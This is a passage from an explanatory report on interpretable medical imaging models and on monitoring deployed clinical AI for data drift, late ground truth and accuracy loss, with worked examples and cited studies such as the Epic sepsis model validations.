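Her evidence about accuracy comes mainly from structured data, such as tables of ages, test results and past events. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more from being able to read the models, because this exposed errors in the data that they could then correct. One way to keep such a model readable is to penalise its length during training:

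minimise: share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program keeps an extra rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

A short list of rules works well when it uses facts that already mean something to a doctor, such as a patient's age. A single X-ray pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Babic and colleagues expect that readable models will often be less accurate for images and genetic data. Grote therefore distinguishes strong interpretability, as in a short decision tree, from moderate interpretability, in which a deep network contains a readable part. He doubts that a decision tree could replace a high-performing network for reading scans, so Rudin's claim about image diagnosis depends on moderately interpretable designs.

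### How a concept bottleneck reaches a diagnosis

A concept bottleneck is a network that must identify named findings in an image before it gives a diagnosis. The first part is an ordinary deep network, trained on images that people have labelled with each finding, and it outputs a probability for every finding on a fixed list. The second part takes only these probabilities as input and combines them into a score.

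Suppose the woman whom the imaginary model sent home had gone to a hospital with such a network, and that it used two findings, an opacity in the lung (c₁) and fluid around the lung (c₂):

z = 4c₁ + c₂ − 2.7

As in CheXNet, the sigmoid turns z into a score between 0 and 1.

| | Opacity | Fluid | z | Pneumonia score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own findings | 0.10 | 0.20 | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| After the doctor corrects the opacity | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

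The score is again 0.11, but the doctor can now see that the network detected no opacity. If she sees the shadow behind the heart, she can set the opacity value to 1, and the score rises to 0.82. Her reading differs from the network's output on a specific finding, which she can check on the X-ray. With the opaque model, she could only compare her diagnosis with its score.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck" in 2020 and found that such networks could grade arthritis on knee X-rays about as accurately as ordinary ones. However, someone has to label the findings on the training images, and the network can't use a real sign of disease that isn't among the labelled findings.

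### When a named finding carries something else

The probability of an opacity can also carry information unrelated to opacities. Developers often train both parts of the network together, with a loss that measures the accuracy of both the findings and the diagnosis. If a scanner mark helps to predict pneumonia in the training data, the first part can reduce the loss by giving slightly higher opacity probabilities to images with the mark.

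Suppose two patients have the same opacity and a fluid value of 0.20. The network gives an opacity value of 0.95 to the patient whose image has the mark and 0.65 to the other. Both values mean "opacity probably present", but the formula above turns them into pneumonia scores of 0.79 and 0.52. The whole difference comes from the mark, an effect researchers call concept leakage.

One remedy is to round each finding to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. Both patients then have an opacity value of 1 and a fluid value of 0, so both score 0.79. But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a faint shadow. And it does not help if the mark pushes the opacity value from 0.4 to 0.6, because the value then rounds to 1 instead of 0 and the network reports an opacity. If the two parts are trained separately, the first is no longer rewarded for passing extra information to the second,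 but it can still use the mark to recognise opacities if the mark and opacities tend to occur together in its training data.

An auditor can check a concept bottleneck model for leakage by replacing the network's findings with a radiologist's. If the findings mean what their names suggest, the diagnoses should usually become more accurate. If they become less accurate, the part of the model that makes the diagnosis has probably learned to use information that the names don't cover. Leakage also complicates Rudin's claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, because a concept bottleneck model may match an opaque model partly by using the same hidden information.

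### How a prototype network reaches a diagnosis

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with examples from its training images. Barnett and colleagues built one for mammograms, which they describe in *IAIA-BL* (2021). It classifies the margin, or edge, of a lump, because a lump with a spiky edge is more likely to be cancer than one with a smooth edge. It works as follows:

1. The network receives the part of the mammogram that contains the lump. It does not have to search the whole breast.
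2. Layers from an older network, first trained on everyday photographs, turn this region into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
3. The network measures the distance between each patch and a set of stored prototypes, which are also lists of numbers. According to *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), the final version has four prototypes for smooth edges, three for indistinct edges and four for spiky ones.
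4. It converts each distance into a similarity score, which is high when the patch and the prototype are close.
5. The last layers combine the similarity scores into a probability for each type of edge, and the network uses its assessment of the edge to estimate the risk of cancer.

ProtoPNet, the earlier design on which this one builds, computes the similarity from the distance d like this:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

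Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a patch at a squared distance of 0.1 from a prototype has a similarity of 2.4, and one at a squared distance of 4 has a similarity of 0.2.

The radiologist can see which patch matched which training example, but not why the network rated them as similar. The network measures similarity as the distance between two lists of hidden values, and a match could depend on the spikes or on the brightness typical of one scanner. Barnett and colleagues reduced this risk by having radiologists mark the relevant pixels on some training images and penalising the network when it relied on other areas. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), uses prototypes of several sizes to pick out finer details of the edge.

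Grote asks whether a readable part built into a network really differs from an explanation added afterwards. One difference is that the built-in part helps to produce the diagnosis, but this alone doesn't make a network readable. CheXNet's Grad-CAM map comes from the same calculations as its score, yet nobody can say what CheXNet detected in the coloured regions. A prototype adds an example that a radiologist can compare with the patient's image. The example's value depends on whether the network matched the two images on the same features that look similar to the radiologist.

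### Accuracy against opaque rivals

Grote reports that radiologists who estimated cancer risk from the same kind of images had an AUROC of 0.91, and that Barnett and colleagues' model scored about seven points lower, or roughly 0.84. *IAIA-BL* reports that the model classified edges no less accurately than an ordinary network trained on the same data. This supports Rudin on that narrower task, but it does not show how well the model would detect cancer compared with the best opaque programs, which can learn from far more images because they do not need detailed markings. Grote considers that comparison unresolved.

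AsymMirai, which Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues published in 2024, provides a more direct test. Its opaque rival, Mirai, estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. AsymMirai uses Mirai's early layers to turn the images of the left and right breasts into feature maps, then bases its score on how much the two breasts differ at corresponding places. A radiologist can see which place differed most, though not which hidden features made it differ. These are the AUROCs:

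| | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, AsymMirai kept about 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing for one-year predictions and 76% for five-year predictions. That is impressive for such a simple comparison, but still a real loss. Rudin helped develop both readable mammography models, so a lack of effort or skill is unlikely to explain the loss.

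Another design, BagNet, scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, so a map of them shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Grote reports that BagNet performed nearly as well as the best networks of its time on everyday photographs. He also argues that small differences in benchmark scores can be misleading, because part of the top medical models' lead often comes from peculiarities of the benchmark. This is a good reason to repeat the comparison at other hospitals, but the readable model could lose accuracy there too.

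*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's strictest proposal, under which a hospital could use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision only after proving that no readable model has similar accuracy. This is almost impossible to prove, because someone might later invent a better readable model. For the mammography results, the outcome would also depend on whether a regulator counted 0.79 and 0.84 as similar. Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would give up by using a readable model and decide whether to accept that loss.

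### Consent and the right to contest a result

Doctors can face conflicting duties if an opaque model becomes more accurate than they are. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that doctors would then have to follow the model, much as a general practitioner follows a specialist's reading of a scan. But patients are entitled to share in decisions about their care, and a doctor who doesn't know why the model recommends an operation cannot fully discuss the reasons with them.

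Durán and Jongsma reply that patients mainly need to understand the diagnosis, the possible treatments and their risks. They think the threat to autonomy comes from programs that offer a single treatment, and recommend a ranked list of treatments that doctor and patient can discuss. Grote thinks patients should learn in general terms how the model works, from a consent form or their doctor, but that interpreting explanations of individual outputs would burden them too much.

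General information about a model may be enough for consent, but a patient who contests a result wants to know what happened in her own case. If the model missed her pneumonia, she could ask for a second radiologist to read the X-ray, which wouldn't require anyone to understand the model. But even a complete log would not show how the opacity on her X-ray affected the model's output. With a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts findings such as opacities and then bases its diagnosis on them, she could at least show that the model had failed to detect the opacity.

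In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability do not serve patients' interests. They had earlier suggested that patients might have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. Such a right would not help much if the only alternative were a long wait for a specialist.

Babic and colleagues think that readable models are sometimes worth a loss of accuracy, such as when a program helps decide which patients with kidney damage get scarce dialysis machines. Patients who lose out should be able to know the rules, and the hospital should have fixed them in advance. Babic and colleagues would put accuracy first for a program that detects abnormal heart rhythms. Members of the public may agree, since participants in a citizens' jury study were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than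 in other fields.

### The cost of refusing a better model

Refusing an opaque model can harm patients, but how much depends on what they get instead. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2018 system for retinal scans that made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists, or about 12 fewer errors per 1,000 patients. The difference shrank considerably when the specialists could also see the patients' histories and notes, as they would in a clinic.

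A more accurate model also has to influence doctors' decisions if it is to help patients. Experts often reject a program's advice if they find it opaque, even after seeing it perform well. A readable model that doctors use could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. This argument would be stronger with better evidence that readability helps doctors accept a model's correct advice and reject its errors.

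Suppose an opaque program finds 90 of every 100 cancers at most hospitals, but only 60 at hospitals with a scanner that confuses it. A readable program finds 85 everywhere. If a share s of equally large hospitals has the problem scanner, the opaque program finds on average

90 − 30s

cancers out of 100. The two programs are equally good when s is one sixth. If only 5% of hospitals have the scanner, choosing the readable program means missing 3.5 more cancers in every 100. If half of them have it, choosing the opaque program means missing 10 more.

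Grote would lean towards the readable program because he prefers a model that performs consistently to one that is excellent in most places and fails badly in others. He acknowledges that this is a value judgment. Choosing the readable program for this reason also assumes that readable models are more consistent, which the mammography studies do not establish. Both models in those studies begin with ordinary network layers, which could also make errors on images from a new scanner.

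Which program is better also depends on whether hospitals notice the problem. If hospitals with the scanner switch the program off and go back to radiologists who find 80 of every 100 cancers, the average becomes 90 − 10s. The opaque program is then better unless more than half of the hospitals have the scanner.

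## How are the incoming data checked?

A hospital can often detect a new scanner or a different mix of patients before it knows whether its model has become less accurate. The true diagnosis may take weeks to arrive, but software can compare each new image with the model's training and test data immediately, without anyone having to understand how the model works.

### File and metadata rules

Hospitals store scans in a standard format called DICOM. The header of each file holds metadata such as the body part, the view, the patient's age, the scanner model and the exposure settings. Simple checks of the header can screen out many unsuitable images. A program for frontal chest X-rays of adults should reject a side view, a knee, a child's X-ray, or a file with no view recorded.

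In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) simulated the failure of such a rule by sending side views to a network trained only on frontal chest X-rays. The network's AUROC over ten findings fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and then to about 0.75 when they removed the frontal images.

Rules can also block images that a program should process. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of these outline organs or process images and don't make diagnoses, but they depend on metadata in the same way. After a scan's description in the header changed, the rules no longer recognised the scan, and a program that maps nerve fibres in the brain stopped running. Staff noticed because the program's weekly count of runs dropped to zero.

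Another program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. The error reports looked like separate problems until the team analysed them together at an annual review and found that the program could not process very large images or very thin slices. It often ran for over an hour on the large images before failing, while specialists working without it had a median turnaround of 44 minutes. The team changed the rules to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The clinic's software also sends an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time or a setting falls outside the range seen before.

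Metadata can be wrong, and even a skull can end up among chest X-rays, so hospitals need to check the image as well.

### Image quality

Software can easily measure the quality of an image if it has a perfect version for comparison. Hospitals rarely have one, so the software usually has to score the image without it. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* (Ozer, Guler and colleagues, 2026) lists typical faults, including blur from movement in MRI, poor contrast in low-dose CT, and clips or buttons that cover part of the lung. Even a small fault can ruin a scan if it hides the diseased area.

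Ozer and colleagues trained networks to recognise foreign objects on chest X-rays and badly angled MRI scans of the heart, and used heat maps to locate the fault. In a test of whether the hottest point fell on the fault, their preferred method scored 0.863 for the X-rays and 0.778 for the MRI scans, where 1 is perfect. A misleading heat map does less harm when checking image quality than in a diagnosis, because a technician can easily check the highlighted spot for an object such as a button.

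Some scanner faults change only the fine grain of an image. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) describes a method for detecting them. Its developers had no images from faulty machines, so they X-rayed a clock at different doses and distances and used the changed settings as a substitute for faults. The method could succeed on these images and still miss real faults.

Patients whose images fail a strict quality check need another scan or get no result, as happened with the dark retinal photographs in Thailand.

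### Images unlike the training data

An image can be sharp and have correct metadata yet look unlike anything in the training set. Researchers call such an image out-of-distribution. Software can look for these images by reducing each incoming image to one or more numbers and flagging values far from those of the training images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* checks incoming images with control charts, which factories use to spot faulty products. A control chart plots each new value against upper and lower limits calculated from reference data. The method detected CT slices taken in an unusual direction, X-rays of other body parts, children's chest X-rays, and chest X-rays from a different source.

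The limits determine the number of false alarms. If the values follow a bell curve and the limits are three standard deviations from the average, the chart flags 0.27% of ordinary images. At 100 images a day, that is about one false alarm every four days. Narrower limits would catch more unfamiliar images but also flag more ordinary ones.

Soin and colleagues distinguish a single unusual image from drift, a change over time in the data as a whole. A doctor can disregard the model's output for a patient whose image is unusual, but drift may require the hospital to retrain the model or stop using it. Drift can occur even when no individual image is unusual. For example, the share of portable X-rays, which technicians take at the bedside, could double even if the model was trained on thousands of them.

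### Comparing a batch with a reference period

To detect drift, software compares a recent batch of data, such as the last 30 days, with a reference period in which the model's accuracy was known. For a single number, such as age, it can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If F(x) is the share of patients with a value of x or less, the test finds the largest gap between the two periods:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

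Suppose 40% of patients in the reference period were aged 60 or under, compared with 25% now. If this is the largest gap at any age cutoff, D is 0.15. With 500 patients in each batch, chance would produce a D above about 0.09 only 5% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant. With 100 in each batch, the threshold is about 0.19, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. For categorical variables such as sex or view, a chi-square test compares the numbers of patients in each category.

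Testing every pixel of an image this way would not be useful. Instead, a network first turns each image into an embedding, a list of hidden values that summarises it. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the embeddings of the two batches:

MMD² = ‖average of φ(new embeddings) − average of φ(reference embeddings)‖²

The function φ expands each embedding into a longer list of features, so that the test can detect changes that leave the average embedding the same. Suppose a hidden value was 0 for every reference image and is −1 for half of the new images and +1 for the rest. Its average is still 0. But if φ lists both the value and its square, the average square rises from 0 to 1, and MMD² is 1.

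To test whether chance could explain the result, the software mixes the two batches, splits them again at random and recalculates MMD². It repeats this, for example, 999 times. If 9 of these random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999), or 0.01.

### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index to check whether loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. It also works for medical data. If q is a group's share of the reference data and p is its share now, the index is

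PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

Suppose portable X-rays rise from 20% to 40% of a hospital's intake:

| | Reference share q | Current share p | (p − q) · ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable X-rays | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Other X-rays | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.196 before rounding. Under the usual banking cut-offs, set out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. The rise in portable X-rays is therefore a small change on both scales. If their share had reached 41%, the index would have been 0.215, which is a substantial change on the medical scale but still a small one on the banking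 scale.

Yurdakul and Naranjo point out in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that people use such cut-offs without considering how often they lead to errors. How large the index can get by chance depends on the number of images and groups. With 1,000 X-rays in each batch and two groups, the index would exceed about 0.008 by chance only 5% of the time. With 100 X-rays in each batch and ten groups, it would exceed 0.25 by chance nearly one time in five. The formula also fails for a new scanner, because it divides by the scanner's share of the reference data, which is zero. A simple alert for new scanner models avoids this problem.

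The index also does not show whether accuracy changed. Suppose the share of portable X-rays rises from 20% to 40%, and pneumonia is equally common on portable and ordinary X-rays. If the model finds 90% of cases on ordinary X-rays but 70% on portable ones, its overall sensitivity falls from 86% to 82%. If it finds 85% on both, its sensitivity does not change, and if it does better on portable X-rays, its sensitivity rises. The index is 0.196 in all three cases. It would also be 0.196 if the share of portable X-rays fell from 40% to 20%.

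### Detecting drift in chest X-rays

Soin and colleagues combined several of these statistics into one score. Their network used CheXNet's design. Their data came from a Spanish hospital, with 2013 as the reference year and 2014 as the test year. For each day, the software compared the previous 30 days with the reference data, using the metadata, the embeddings and the network's outputs. It skipped any period with fewer than 150 examinations. The researchers used the test statistics rather than the p-values, which fluctuated too much, and gave more weight to statistics that had tracked accuracy on earlier data.

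The score detected the side views that lowered the AUROC. It also detected children's X-rays without using metadata, although the data changed much more than the accuracy did. In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the incoming images with ones that were difficult for the network, and the score fell along with the AUROC. That result is less impressive because they had set the weights using difficult images chosen in a similar way.

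In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied subtler changes in 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. They applied MMD to embeddings, to a network's outputs for 14 findings, and to both together. The combined method detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the average AUROC hardly changed.

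The researchers then created artificial drift by replacing part of a batch with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each batch, the combined method detected the change when they replaced 5% of the batch with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when they used patients over 65. These replacements raised the younger group's share from about 6% to about 11% and the older group's from about 62% to about 73%. Kore and colleagues could not explain why the method was less sensitive to some groups than to others.

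Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers replaced 40% of the images with images of men, the method detected the change with 4,000 images per batch. With 500, it detected no change, even when they replaced 50%. A large hospital might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

The average AUROC stayed fairly stable in most of these tests, although results for individual findings sometimes changed more. In other studies, drift and lower accuracy occurred together. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a program that checks the position of feeding tubes. Changes in the X-ray manufacturer, the patients' age and the hospital department all lowered its AUROC, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the changes, though the evidence was weakest for the department.

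### A real change in how a hospital took X-rays

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) applied an updated version of the CheXstray method to 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital. During the pandemic, the share of images taken from front to back, as bedside X-rays usually are, rose from under 20% to over 40%. This closely resembles the example of the portable X-rays. The heart looks larger on front-to-back images, and the network's AUROC for an enlarged heart fell and stayed low, but its AUROC rose for lung opacity and, slightly, for pneumonia.

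The change of view may not explain the whole decline. The researchers date the change of view to around June 2020 but report that most of the changes in accuracy began in mid-March.

Their drift score had an alarm threshold of 10, which they set without using the pandemic data. It gave no false alarms before Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on March 10, 2020, and crossed the threshold about four weeks later. Part of this delay comes from the 30-day batches, which at first still contained mostly older images. The table shows how often the AUROC stayed within its normal range, defined as three standard deviations either side of the reference average:

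| Finding | Drift score below 10 | Drift score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

An AUROC outside the normal range could be better or worse than before, so an alarm was a reason to measure accuracy but did not show that it had fallen. When the score was below 10, accuracy for an enlarged heart was still outside its normal range 29% of the time, although Merkow and colleagues write that accuracy stayed consistently within range at such scores. The table also covers essentially one event, the pandemic, at one hospital.

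After the data settled into a new pattern, the researchers made the last three months of 2020 the new reference period, and the drift score returned to normal. Resetting the reference period doesn't change the model, so a hospital that does this without first measuring the model's accuracy could make a permanent decline look normal.

Tests on real drift are still uncommon. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* uses simulated changes in retinal photographs and recommends testing the method on the history of a deployed system before using it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring in practice often still relies on informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of harm.

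### Alarms without harm

A hospital that tests many measures will get many false alarms. If it runs 20 independent tests a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 64%. Stricter limits reduce this problem, but in large batches even trivial differences are statistically significant. Merkow and colleagues found that p-values repeatedly triggered alarms without any substantial change in the data, even after a correction for the number of tests. Their score instead measures the size of a change.

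Even a large, real change can be harmless. In the six-weight toy network, a monitor that compared hidden values would detect patient A's scanner mark, although the mark did not affect the score.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on two chest X-ray networks. One monitor was based on the networks' hidden values and the other on their outputs. The researchers altered the hidden values in six ways that left all of the outputs unchanged. The hidden-value monitor raised an alarm every time, while the output monitor never did. The researchers also altered the images themselves, for example by making them brighter or blurrier. The hidden-value monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. Both rarely raised an alarm for unaltered images.

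Changes in the outputs were not a reliable measure of harm either. The average change in the networks' probabilities best predicted how much the errors in those probabilities grew, but it predicted the loss of AUROC worse than guessing the average loss did. A measure based on hidden values predicted that loss best. The changes to the data were artificial, and both networks fell short of the minimum AUROC the researchers had set beforehand. The result for harmless changes also held for two other, more accurate networks.

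If an alarm reflects a change only in the hidden values, Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check the scanner settings and image processing. They say staff should normally withdraw or recalibrate the model only if its outputs or later diagnoses also point to a problem.

### Laboratory results

Many diagnostic models use blood test results, which can drift even when the test's name stays the same. Li and Plebani explain that a result depends on the method, unit, calibration, analyser and reagent batch, as well as the condition of the sample. A model trained on results from one analyser may therefore do worse with another, even if both laboratories use the same name and unit for the test.

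A wrong unit is often easy to catch. A normal blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L is 99 mg/dL, so a value of 5.5 in a field for mg/dL would be impossibly low for a healthy patient. But if a new reagent raises every result by 5%, most values still look normal, and the hospital has to compare whole batches to notice. Li and Plebani also recommend monitoring how many values are missing, since a change in testing habits can affect a model even if the results are accurate.

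Noori and colleagues describe a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel used to predict, from 48 inputs, which patients would need hospital care. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, and a few months later the monitoring system detected the change in the results. The researchers simulated leaving the change uncorrected. After 18 months, the predicted risk would have been wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. These errors are small, and the researchers do not report whether they would have changed which patients got follow-up from a nurse. The same change in a more influential input could have caused larger errors.

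### Harm without an alarm

A monitor can also miss a change because it discards some of the data. Badea and colleagues' first monitor compressed each network's 1,024 hidden values into 64 numbers. When they made a change that affected only the discarded information, the monitor raised no alarm in any of six tests. That change was harmless, but the monitor could miss a harmful one in the same way.

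More seriously, the relation between the data and the disease can change while the data stay the same. Soin and colleagues give the example of a model that uses chest X-rays to predict which COVID-19 patients will die. As treatment improves, a patient with a given X-ray becomes more likely to survive. The images and the model's scores may look the same as before, but the scores now overstate the risk. Soin and colleagues assumed in their experiments that no such change occurred. A hospital has to compare the scores with what happened to the patients to detect such a change.

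## How is accuracy tracked when the true diagnosis arrives late or never?

To check a model's scores, a hospital has to find out what happened to the patients. For a suspected tumour, the answer may come from a biopsy several weeks later. A patient whose X-ray looked normal may never have another test, and if she falls ill, she may go to a different hospital. Doctors also tend to confirm severe disease sooner than mild disease, so a hospital that scores its model on last month's confirmed cases may be testing it mainly on severe ones, which tend to be easier to detect.

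### Patients nobody follows up

Doctors order more tests for patients the model flags, so the hospital learns more about the model's false alarms than about the cases it missed. Statisticians have known about this distortion, called verification bias, since at least 1983.

Suppose 100 patients have a tumour and the model flags 60 of them. All 60 get a CT scan, which confirms the tumour. Only 4 of the other 40 get a scan, for some unrelated reason, and their tumours are found too. The hospital now knows of 64 tumours, 60 of which the model flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is really 60%.

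If the hospital knows the share v of unflagged patients who had a scan, it can correct the figure:

sensitivity = flagged cases / (flagged cases + unflagged cases found / v)

Here that gives 60 / (60 + 4 / 0.1), or 60%. The correction assumes that the unflagged patients who had a scan resemble those who did not. If doctors scanned the unflagged patients who looked ill, the formula overestimates the number of missed tumours and makes the model look worse than it is.

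### Predictions that change the outcome

A model that predicts future illness can also look less accurate than it is, because doctors act on its predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can offer high-risk patients an early follow-up appointment, and the more returns these appointments prevent, the less accurate the model looks. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would have returned without the appointments, and the appointments prevent half of these returns. The model then appears to have been right about 20% of the flagged patients instead of 40%.

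The bias can also go the other way. Feng and colleagues mention that emergency staff may be more likely to readmit a patient the model has already labelled high-risk, which makes the prediction come true.

A hospital could remove the first bias by deciding at random who gets an appointment, but few hospitals would withhold treatment for a dangerous illness at random to measure a model's accuracy. Without randomization, the hospital has to adjust for patients with high scores getting more appointments. This works only if every kind of patient had some chance of not getting one. If all high-risk patients get an appointment, the records contain no evidence of what would have happened to them without it.

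### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that regularly scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis. The model is a logistic regression rather than a deep network, and it adds up weighted inputs much as CheXNet's last layer does. It was opaque to hospitals because Epic kept it proprietary.

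Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

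Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about when sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 at other hospitals.

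Timing alone can account for a large difference. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system, which calculated the AUROC for three sets of predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
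| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The researchers think the model's inputs reflected this suspicion, so its scores rose once doctors had begun to act. A hospital that monitored accuracy over the whole stay would have seen a good result, 0.87, even though the model was close to guessing when a warning would have been most useful.

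Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from many small decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. It fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted just the predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the second version depends much less on doctors' suspicion than the first.

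Even so, when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because these patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic recommends disregarding scores that early.

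### Silent running

Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same patients because the hospitals kept the old one running in the background. In silent running, or shadow mode, a program processes real patients' data but doctors don't see the results. Hospitals more often run a program this way before they start using it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital service that ran a chest X-ray program in shadow mode and reviewed its outputs afterwards.

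In a silent trial, doctors don't see the program's predictions, so the predictions cannot affect treatment or outcomes. Verification bias can still distort the accuracy estimate. If the program flags a tumour that no doctor suspects, nobody orders a scan, and the correct prediction may be recorded as a false alarm. A silent trial also cannot show how doctors will respond to the program, and its results apply to later use only if the patients and equipment stay much the same. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that hospitals still have no formal guidance on how to run such a trial.

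In the comparison of the sepsis models, doctors saw only the new version's alerts. The study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order them could help a patient meet that definition. This may have slightly favoured the new version, although it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Expert review of a random sample

The most direct way to obtain ground truth is to have experts read a random sample of the images without seeing the model's results. For a rare disease, the sample has to be very large. If 1% of patients have the disease, 10,000 examinations contain about 100 cases. When the measured sensitivity is s and there are n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

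1.96 · √(s(1 − s) / n)

With s = 0.9 and n = 100, the margin of error is 0.059, so the true sensitivity could be from about 84% to 96%. Halving the margin would take 40,000 examinations.

Experts can save time by reading all the flagged images and a random sample of the others. Suppose the model flags 500 of the 10,000 patients, including 90 of the 100 with the disease. The experts read those 500 images and a random 1,000 of the remaining 9,500. On average, the random sample contains about one of the ten missed cases, and about a third of the time it contains none. Each missed case they find counts as 9.5, so the estimated sensitivity is 100% if they find none, 90% if they find one and 83% if they find two. The experts read 85% fewer images, but the estimate is much less certain.

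*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that when a program reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals can no longer compare its reports with a radiologist's. It suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the program called normal. Such a sample may be the only routine check on a program that works alone. If radiologists found no errors in 1,000 of these X-rays, the true error rate could still be 0.3%, or about 28 missed patients among 9,500.

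Expert review also depends on the experts being right. A radiologist reading the same image as the model may miss the same faint tumour, which only a biopsy or a later scan would reveal.

### Agreement with radiology reports

Radiologists already write reports on most scans, and language models can extract diagnoses from them, which gives a hospital a label for nearly every patient at little cost. But reports leave out a lot. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) describes a dataset of 650 chest X-rays. People who read the images labelled all of them for collapsed lung, while two people who read only the reports could label just 129 and 141. A hospital can treat unmentioned findings as absent, but any finding the radiologist overlooked will then be wrongly labelled as absent.

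The comparison is also unreliable if the radiologist saw the model's output before writing the report, because accepting a wrong suggestion then counts as agreement. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a monitoring platform with two commercial chest X-ray programs at two British hospital groups. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the programs' findings in ten sessions over three months, with 18 X-rays per session. Agreement did not change significantly at one site, but at the other the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

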